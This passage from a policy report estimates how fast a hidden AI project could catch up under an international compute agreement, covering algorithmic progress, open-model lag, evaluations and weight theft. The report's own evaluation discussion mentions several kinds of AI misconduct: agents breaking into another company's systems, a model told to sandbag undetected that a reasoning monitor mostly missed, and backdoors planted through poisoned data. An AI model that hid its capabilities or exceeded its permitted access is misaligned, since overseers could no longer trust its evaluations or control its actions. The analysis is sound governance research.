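| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. A hidden project that divided its hardware the same way would need four to ten times as many H100-years as the previous table shows. With threefold yearly progress, reproducing the model after three years would take about 6,600 to 15,000 H100-years in all, instead of 1,500. With sixfold progress, it would take 820 to 1,900.

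A project that only copies might skip many of these experiments. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai was also following the leaders and spent about the same share on experiments and other research as OpenAI did. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo models, and without them its final runs would account for about 12% of spending. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Until there is more evidence, a treaty inspector should not assume that a follower needs only the hardware for the final run.

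### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents the main objection to applying these rates to a hidden project. The 2024 estimate of threefold yearly progress implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that improvement to particular inventions.

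The researchers trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. The modern components together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested raised the total to 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

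Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by repeating the comparison at different scales. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a design that replaced an older one called the LSTM. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest comparison and 29 times as efficient in a larger one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and it also helps more at larger scales. These two changes account for 88% of the improvement the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

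On this account, much of the measured progress came from developers moving to larger training runs, where existing inventions helped more. Developers whose runs stayed small gained much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods brought only about a 20-fold improvement over the whole period, less than the improvement from hardware.

This threatens a hidden project less than it first appears to, because an H100 performs 10¹⁶ operations in about 25 seconds. A project with 10,000 H100e could do a training run thousands of times larger than the 2023 scale in the extrapolation, so it would get the full benefit of the Transformer. It would have difficulty with future methods if the declared developers invent techniques that help only above 10²⁸ FLOP, because a project limited to 10²⁶ FLOP would gain little from copying them. It might not even recognise these techniques as useful, because they can look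 unimpressive in small tests.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the rate of progress depends on the starting point. A series of ever larger modern models appears to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against the LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer, with no yearly progress. A hidden project that starts in 2026 already has the Transformer and cannot gain from adopting it again, so historical rates of three- or sixfold may be too optimistic for it.

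This problem affects Scher's estimate less. He compared models with the same score, so a developer could not raise his measure just by training a larger model. But his figures include the help that small models get from larger ones, which a hidden project might not have.

The largest models in the experiments behind the objection had only 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusion rests on an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. The team relied on published estimates for the effect of better data and did not cover post-training. Ho points out in Epoch AI's review that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale.

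A later experiment also suggests that data is important. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained models using methods and public data sets from each period between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest data, while the newest methods made it 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest methods. Used together, newer data and methods made training 1.57 times as efficient each year. After three years at that rate, the model in the earlier example would still require about 10,000 H100-years.

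That is probably too pessimistic at the scale of a real project. The experiment left out synthetic data and used easy benchmarks, and Patel and Han believe that many modern methods are valuable because they keep very large training runs from failing. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models most. A hidden project could download public data sets like anyone else, but companies' private data would be much harder to get.

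### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI tracks how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, or six months if the open-weight model had to outscore every closed model. The lag was three months in a similar analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

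The true lag is probably longer. Some developers tune their models to public benchmarks, and according to *How far behind are open models*, such benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On cyber tasks, the lag in October 2026 was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased.

The estimates below come from the data behind the four-month figure. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The H100-years use the same conversion as before. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

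| Model | Company | Release | Training FLOP | H100-years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 320 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 5,300 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 340 | 146.5 |
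| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 460 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. Moonshot matched Grok 4 less than seven months later with about 1/86 of the compute, but xAI probably used far more than it needed to, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about 1/11 of the compute.

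A model can score well on benchmarks without being useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with the original R1, but that two Chinese models of mid-2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. If this is right, followers are now reproducing practical abilities as well as benchmark scores.

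The Chinese companies did this with modest research budgets. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, MiniMax could have rented 5,000 to 11,000 chips for a year with what it spent, Z.ai 8,000 to 16,000, and OpenAI 190,000 to 380,000. A hidden project with 10,000 H100e could therefore have matched the research hardware of a company that was months behind the frontier.

Those budgets are from 2024 and 2025, and the leaders' spending has grown quickly since. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has suggested that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.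 A follower that wants to stay only months behind has to keep adding hardware, and a hidden project would struggle to do that unnoticed.

### Turning a compute gap into a time lag

The equation from Ho and colleagues gives an estimate of how far behind a hidden project would be. If one developer has the same methods as another but a tenth of the training compute, its models score 0.39 points lower. The frontier has risen by about 0.55 points a year, so the smaller developer is about eight months behind. This is close to the lag of the Chinese companies after allowing for bias in public benchmarks.

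| Training compute relative to the leader | Capability gap (points) | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.39 | 8 months |
| 1/40 | 0.62 | 14 months |
| 1/200 | 0.89 | 19 months |

In the running example, the hidden project has 1/40 as much compute as each of the five equal companies, and 1/200 as much as all the declared developers together. Its models lag by far less than those fractions suggest because each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. A project with 0.5% of the declared developers' compute might still have models as good as theirs were a year or two earlier.

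If the project used the same methods as everyone else but got no new chips, it would improve by about 0.3 points a year, so it would fall more than five months further behind each year. These calculations extrapolate a relationship measured on three families of Llama models to much larger training runs, and they assume that new methods help equally at every scale. If the best new methods help large runs more, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the lag would be longer.

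A rival 19 months behind is unlikely to gain a decisive lead through its own models, but it could build anything dangerous that the declared developers had built, about 19 months later.

### What a hidden project might lack

Chinese companies have kept up in an open industry, where they have access to published research, their rivals' models and rented foreign chips. An agreement could restrict each of these. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) analyzes how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute compete, and concludes that help from others matters more than their own inventions.

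The analysis finds no reason to expect poorer companies to innovate faster. The companies with the most compute can test more ideas at large scale, and they pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek has also made notable improvements, and a shortage of chips may push researchers towards riskier ideas that save compute.

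Developers can sometimes copy a leading AI system within months. A small academic team working from limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of a speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1. But even a developer that could copy perfectly would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep advancing during that time. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

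A hidden project would publish nothing for small developers to copy, but under an agreement it might also have less published research to learn from. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that catch-up could slow considerably if leading companies kept their methods and data to themselves, although small developers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress was shared. An agreement that required developers to publish all their research would instead speed up catch-up.

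Distillation probably gives followers the largest advantage. Epoch AI estimates that it can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction is larger for narrow skills, which may be all a military project needs. Smaller student models perform worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion 33.8%. A developer still has to do much of the reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

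A secret project might still be able to distil declared developers' models. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, perhaps 100 billion tokens of text, and about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. As long as declared developers sell access to their best models, a government could collect that much through front companies. The developers could limit access to their strongest models, and they would have good reason to do so if an agreement depended on it.

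Chips would be harder to replace. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports, citing MiniMax's prospectus, that the company has no training clusters of its own. Z.ai also appears to rely mainly on rented computing. A hidden project could not openly rent thousands of chips from a monitored data centre, so it would have to run its own site with hardware that its government had hidden, smuggled or manufactured. The Chinese companies show how little hardware a competent follower needs, but they don't show how easily a government could assemble that hardware in secret.

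The equation gives a rough idea of how much each kind of help is worth. If distillation saves a threefold amount of compute, losing it would add about four months to the project's lag. Losing access to new methods would eventually add much more to the lag. If the declared developers kept improving at their recent pace, a project with a fixed stock of chips would fall another year behind every year unless its own researchers, human or automated, found improvements.

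## What evaluations of dangerous models imply about a dangerous successor

A hidden project that trails the declared developers by a year or two could eventually build whatever they have built, so the danger depends on what their models can already do. AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test new models for abilities that could cause mass harm. The results help narrow down *T*, the effective compute needed to train a dangerous successor, which the earlier example arbitrarily set at 10²⁸ FLOP.

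The definition of a dangerous successor covers two abilities, which developers test for separately: causing catastrophic harm and carrying on AI research without people. By late 2026, a leading model may have acquired the first, but the published evidence indicates that none had the second.

### Cyberattacks

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above "High" in its safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in February, seven months earlier.

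The rating draws on tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering any ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some security protections, and 12 more hours to break into the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

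An outside company, Irregular, set Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, so outsiders could dispute the rating. Astra's perfect score on one benchmark is weak evidence, because OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about the tested flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The catastrophes that OpenAI prepares for include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.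 The results make these catastrophes more plausible, but the tests did not include people defending such systems.

Other companies use different criteria. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the Astra announcement and reported in its *System Card* (2026) that it saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". In November, it released Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for cybersecurity, which rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Rediscovering known flaws is a different test from breaking into a hardened system, so these figures cannot show whether Mythos would meet OpenAI's definition. Parties to an agreement would need to apply the same tests to every model before using such ratings as a threshold.

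### Chemical and biological weapons

Both companies distinguish between helping people make known weapons and helping experts create new ones. OpenAI rates Astra as High in this area, meaning it might give novices meaningful help with known threats. The model scored 56% on virology troubleshooting questions on which human experts averaged 22%. OpenAI calls the rating precautionary because laboratory trials might show that good answers on paper don't help novices much in practice. Astra fell short on all four current tests for the Critical level, which concerns new threats.

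Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Opus 5.5. It treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to new ones. It kept this assessment for Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 for research tasks, and graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

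A major power already employs people who could make known weapons, so if a hidden project built a model that helped novices make them, it would add little to the government's own arsenal, though the model would be dangerous if it leaked. A model that helped experts design new weapons would give the government a capability it did not already have.

### Research without people

Astra does not reach even the High level on OpenAI's scale for AI self-improvement. It scored 78% on a test of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. That is below the level OpenAI would take as a sign of High capability. Astra also beat its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip, but OpenAI says this does not show that it can design and run training at the frontier.

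Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The company's internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the judgment about Mythos. A few days before the release, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. METR's figure is for a newer internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability, so he thinks Anthropic cannot confidently rule out a doubling.

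He is probably right that the margin is too small for confidence. But people can work twice as fast with a tool that cannot do their jobs. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for replacing all human researchers was an eightfold speed-up. Even METR's upper figure is well below that, so the dispute is about how much AI helps researchers, and neither side claims that AI can replace them.

The evidence for "not yet" has other weaknesses. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that those tests were no longer informative. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic has since rewritten its thresholds for automated research and for new weapons, as its *Risk Report* (2026) shows, so findings from before and after the change may not be comparable.

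Models could also hide what they can do. OpenAI instructed Astra to fail some questions on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back in the real evaluations. Still, an inspectorate could not treat a seized model's low score as proof that the model was safe.

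### The missing compute figures

OpenAI's system card does not give Astra's training compute, and there appears to be no public FLOP estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. The largest published estimate mentioned so far, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

The number of chips allows a rough calculation. Greg Brockman said that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar figure for its Grace Blackwell systems, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The report does not give the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, at 30% utilisation. In the same time, 100,000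 of them would complete

5 × 10²⁸ × 100,000 ÷ 3,700,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This is nearly three times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI's chip speed matches 8-bit arithmetic, and training at 16 bits would halve the total. Separately, a 50-day run would halve the total and a 200-day run would double it. Astra's training compute could therefore plausibly be from 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Counting hardware time avoids the problem of precision. A hundred thousand GB200s equal about 250,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 68,000 H100-years over 100 days. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that OpenAI's largest planned site, in Texas, holds 1.02 million H100e and supplies them with 824 megawatts. At the same power per H100e, a hidden project would need about 200 megawatts, excluding cooling, to repeat Astra's training in 100 days.

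The project in the running example, which has 500,000 H100e, could do it in about seven weeks using all its chips. It would probably have a quarter of them available for training runs, and would then need six to seven months.

These figures show what OpenAI spent, which may be more than a dangerous model requires, because OpenAI also wanted Astra to write software, prove theorems and fill in online forms. A government that wanted only a cyber weapon might need less, but no published test shows how much less.

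### What open-weight models add

Anyone can test an open-weight model, and developers often publish enough about its training to estimate the compute. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones.

On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute concluded that leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October figure of 6 to 7 months is at the upper end of the institute's 4-to-7-month range.

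On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models including GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Four months after GPT-5.3-Codex was released, anyone could download a model that did about as well on those tasks.

That model probably took far less compute than Astra. Even if it took ten times Kimi K2.5's 460 H100-years, 10,000 H100e could have trained it in less than six months. Some closed models took no more compute than that. Lockwood's *MAI-1* reports that Microsoft trained the base of its MAI-Thinking-1 model, which has 35 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 500 H100-years.

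If the same lag applied to Astra, an open-weight model would match its cyber abilities between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of extrapolation. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute has seen, and its results do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce them. AISI adds that a lag in cyber skills is not evidence of the lag in other abilities, so the figure cannot be used for biology or AI research. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, which makes them easier targets than a well-run company.

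If an open-weight model reached Astra's level, a hidden project would add little to the danger of cyberattacks, because every government and many criminal groups could download the model. An agreement meant to prevent that danger would have to restrict the release of model weights as well as the number of hidden chips.

### Starting from an existing model

The inequality for a dangerous successor assumes that the project trains its model from scratch. A project that already has a pre-trained base model needs only the compute for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. If post-training takes a share *s* of the total compute, the project needs *s* × *T*.

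There appears to be no public figure for *s* in the leading models of 2026. OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs are big enough that it manages them separately. After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI held back some of these runs, which were intended for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large one on 28 August. This suggests that OpenAI expects to get stronger models by training an existing one further, but it has not disclosed how much compute that takes.

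The table shows the effect of two illustrative values of *s*. It uses the estimate of 68,000 H100-years for Astra and assumes that the project uses all its chips for the run.

| Starting point | H100-years needed | With 10,000 H100e | With 100,000 H100e | With 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68,000 | 7 years | 8 months | 7 weeks |
| A base model as good as Astra's, *s* = 50% | 34,000 | 3.5 years | 4 months | 25 days |
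| A base model as good as Astra's, *s* = 10% | 6,800 | 8 months | 25 days | 5 days |
| A stolen copy of Astra | 0 | No training | No training | No training |

Adding experiments in the proportions that Denain and Wu found would multiply the figures in the middle rows by four to ten. The project would have to steal the base model too, because no open-weight model is known to be as good. An open-weight model would be easier to obtain, but a weaker starting point. In under three weeks, a project with 10,000 H100e could match the compute used for all of Kimi K2.5's training, but no published result shows how close that much further training would bring an open-weight model to Astra.

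With a stolen copy of Astra, the project would need only enough hardware to run it. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. If it were as large as the model in Dean's forecast, its weights would take up 5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 63 of them could hold the weights, and perhaps 100 could run the model. In OpenAI's test on the browser, Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself at a time. A cluster of 100 H100s might be able to run that many at low speed.

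The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but a thief could not be stopped by those refusals for long. AISI notes that people with access to a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily. For a government with a stolen model, about a hundred hidden chips may therefore be enough to matter, which is closer to MIRI's 16-chip limit than to the hundreds of thousands needed to repeat the training.

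### The motives for theft

Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that until recently China had little reason to steal American AI. He writes in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) that this is changing because the leading models are beginning to offer a tactical advantage, especially in cyber operations. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public, so China could learn the model's capabilities only by stealing it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which are themselves valuable to an attacker.

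Lohn also gives reasons why China might hold back. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China wants cheaper models that are good enough to reach as many users as possible. Beijing blocks American AI services and had not bought the chips that Washington agreed to sell. It may also hesitate to build its cyber operations on a rival's model that could contain hidden triggers, which researchers have planted in models using as few as 250 documents.

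An agreement would give governments more reason to steal model weights. Lohn describes an open race, in which Chinese companies can legally train models about half a year behind the leaders. If an agreement banned that training, a government that wanted a better model would have to hide a large data centre or steal the weights. Inspectors would find theft harder to detect, partly because using a stolen model takes so few chips.

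Developers are treating the risk more seriously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's saved versions and restricts access to them. Anthropic postponed its next big training run partly to better protect its model weights, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. These measures would reduce the danger from a small hidden project more than a lower chip limit would, because a project with a few hundred chips could run a stolen model but would need centuries to train one like Astra.

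### Two values for the absolute threshold

Because the two kinds of danger require different amounts of compute, *T* needs two values.

| | Catastrophic harm, judged by cyberattacks | AI research without people |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, but Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets | Astra is below OpenAI's High level, and Anthropic finds its models far from replacing researchers |
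| Training compute with mid-2026 methods | Roughly 10²⁷ FLOP or less, if OpenAI's rating is right | Probably more than Astra's, with no known upper limit |
| Training time with a quarter of 500,000 H100e | Less than seven months | More than two years if it takes four times Astra's compute |
| If the project steals a finished model | About 100 chips to run it | No such model exists to steal |

The figure of four times Astra's compute comes from OpenAI's reported plan to bring 400,000 GPUs online. A 100-day run on that hardware would use about 270,000 H100-years. It would show whether four times Astra's compute is enough for automated research, though better methods might achieve it with less and a larger run might still fail.

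If OpenAI's rating is right, the 10²⁸ FLOP assumed earlier was about seven times too high for a model capable of serious cyberattacks. A project with 100,000 H100e could train such a model in eight months, so inspectors who took a year to find it would be too late. It is less certain that a government could then use the model to gain power without being noticed.

An agreement can still affect whether a hidden automated research project has to train its own model. If declared developers build a model that does research without people, a government can steal it instead of training one, though it would still need chips for experiments. If the agreement stops developers before they build such a model, the hidden project would have to train one itself, with more compute than any developer is publicly known to have used.

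## A simulated hidden project in the AI 2040 scenario

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the July 2026 scenario that supplied the chip numbers in the running example, contains the most detailed public estimate of how a hidden project would fare under an agreement. The Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* credits the scenario to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote it for the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The group's announcement post, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

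One branch of AI 2040 follows a hidden Chinese project that tries to build superintelligence while a deal with the United States is in force. A supplement on covert projects analyzes the project's prospects. The figures here come from readers' quotations of that supplement and from the authors' comments to readers.

### Terms of the deal

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies continue to train models there, under a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the companies stop advancing capabilities when their systems are about as good as the best human experts, and spend several years using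 those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo adds that developers would publish nearly everything about how they train their models. If the deal broke down, he wants the data centres built under it to be destroyed. The scenario's writers see a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt anything like this plan.

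The hidden project sets a time limit on the plan. Alexander assumes that China has hidden as many chips as it can, and asks how long it would take to turn them into a decisive advantage. He reports that the group's answer is "somewhere north of a decade", so the two governments need to get what they want from the deal before then.

### How many chips could stay hidden

*Additional research for Plan A* considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and competent American enforcement. According to a reader's comment, it estimates that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, with a median of 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). One of the authors replied that the median does not yet account for detection. The published branch of the scenario uses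 a figure of about 500,000 H100e, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

The next table converts these figures, using 200 million as the world total. The conversion is approximate because the supplement's percentages apply to the stock when the deal starts, which would be somewhat larger.

| Estimate | Hidden H100e | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the diversion range | 200,000 | 0.1% |
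| Published branch | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median quoted by the reader | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Top of the diversion range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Alexander's summary | 3 million | 1.5% |

Alexander writes that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is close to the top of the supplement's range, so he may have chosen it to be cautious. Even so, accounts of the same analysis differ sixfold on the size of the hidden project.

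Smuggling offers a partial check on the diversion range. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e of chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China in breach of American export controls. It puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100e, so the smuggled chips made up about 3.3% of the total (range 1.5% to 8%). Even the low estimate is slightly above the top of the diversion range.

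That comparison overstates how easily a government could assemble a hidden project. Smuggled chips are spread over many owners, and a government would need to gather many of them, along with the staff and power to run them, to have a research programme. Many of the chips will also be old by 2029. If smuggling stopped today, the 660,000 H100e would be 0.33% of the scenario's world total, well inside the supplement's range.

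If smuggling instead grew as fast as the industry, smuggled chips would total 6.6 million H100e, or 3.3% of 200 million. The supplement's range therefore depends on American officials enforcing the deal much better than they have enforced export controls. They would have more means of doing so, including Chinese cooperation in tracing chips, but the supplement assumes "competent US execution" without establishing it.

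The world total is also uncertain. An increase from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. If the total instead grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has in recent years, it would reach about 720 million, and a project of 500,000 H100e would have 0.07% of it.

### Why a year of research might take fourteen

One reader was puzzled that the hidden project in the Chinese branch takes more than ten years to do what looked like one year of work. The reader read the scenario to mean that an open race would reach superintelligence in 2031 and that the deal takes full effect in early 2030, so the hidden project would start about a year short of its goal. Yet the project matches top human experts only in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, an author replied that compute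 is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little of it.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, takes six times as long with a tenth of the compute (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). The table extends that rule to larger gaps in compute, where the group has not claimed it holds.

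| Hidden project's compute relative to the frontier | Years needed for one year of frontier progress | Using the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6 | 3.5–8 |
| 1/30 | 14 | 6–22 |
| 1/200 | 62 | 18–120 |

The last row is close to the 69-fold slowdown that Davidson and Houlden's central values imply. The middle row matters because one of the authors, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, wrote that a hidden project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. Fourteen years from early 2030 is 2044, the date that puzzled the reader. Such a simple calculation would not be expected to match this closely, since it leaves out the leaked research and accelerating progress in the group's own model, but it shows that the result is roughly what the group's assumptions imply.

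The timing also depends heavily on the size of the project. It is unclear from the comment whether the thirtyfold gap applies to the 500,000 H100e in the branch or to the 1.5 million quoted as the median. If it applies to the smaller project, one with 1.5 million H100e would need about 6 years instead of 14 and finish around 2036, before the declared developers are ready. If it applies to the larger project, one with 500,000 would need more than 30 years.

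The group's members had different intuitions about hidden projects while they were writing, and they still have "substantial uncertainty" about the analysis. Most of their uncertainty about the effect of compute comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

### The chance of success before 2040

Mitchell Porter, a commenter on Mowshowitz's post, doubted the whole timetable, arguing that the world could not have millions of AI systems at the level of top human experts for years without someone producing superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors asked who would produce it, since research on declared chips would be regulated and open to view. The author argued that a hidden project would struggle to stay undetected, would have little compute, and could not easily use the declared expert-level systems for its research, because inspectors would monitor what people asked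 those systems to do. The author put the chance that such a project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%.

Porter replied that he was worried about the declared systems. He thought humans would lose control of millions of highly intelligent agents no matter how closely they were monitored. He was objecting to the deal as a whole, and if he is right, hidden chips are a secondary problem.

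For comparison, the author put the chance that the deal dissolves or becomes badly degraded by 2040 at about 50%. That makes the deal about five times as likely to fail openly as a hidden project is to reach expert-level AI. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites a similar estimate of 48% within ten years, and objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change that the policy needs.

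The 10% figure also depends on detection continuing to improve. An author said that by 2040 the parties would be very confident that no hidden project existed, because they would have reliable lie detectors and ways to check what computers do without exposing private data. Another comment from the authors' side puts the chance of such lie detectors in this scenario at about two in three. The authors think the other side would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e even without the new tools, but they are less sure.

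### Leaks from published research

The reader also asked why the hidden project would fall so far behind if the declared developers must publish their research, since it could then read almost every new idea as it appears.

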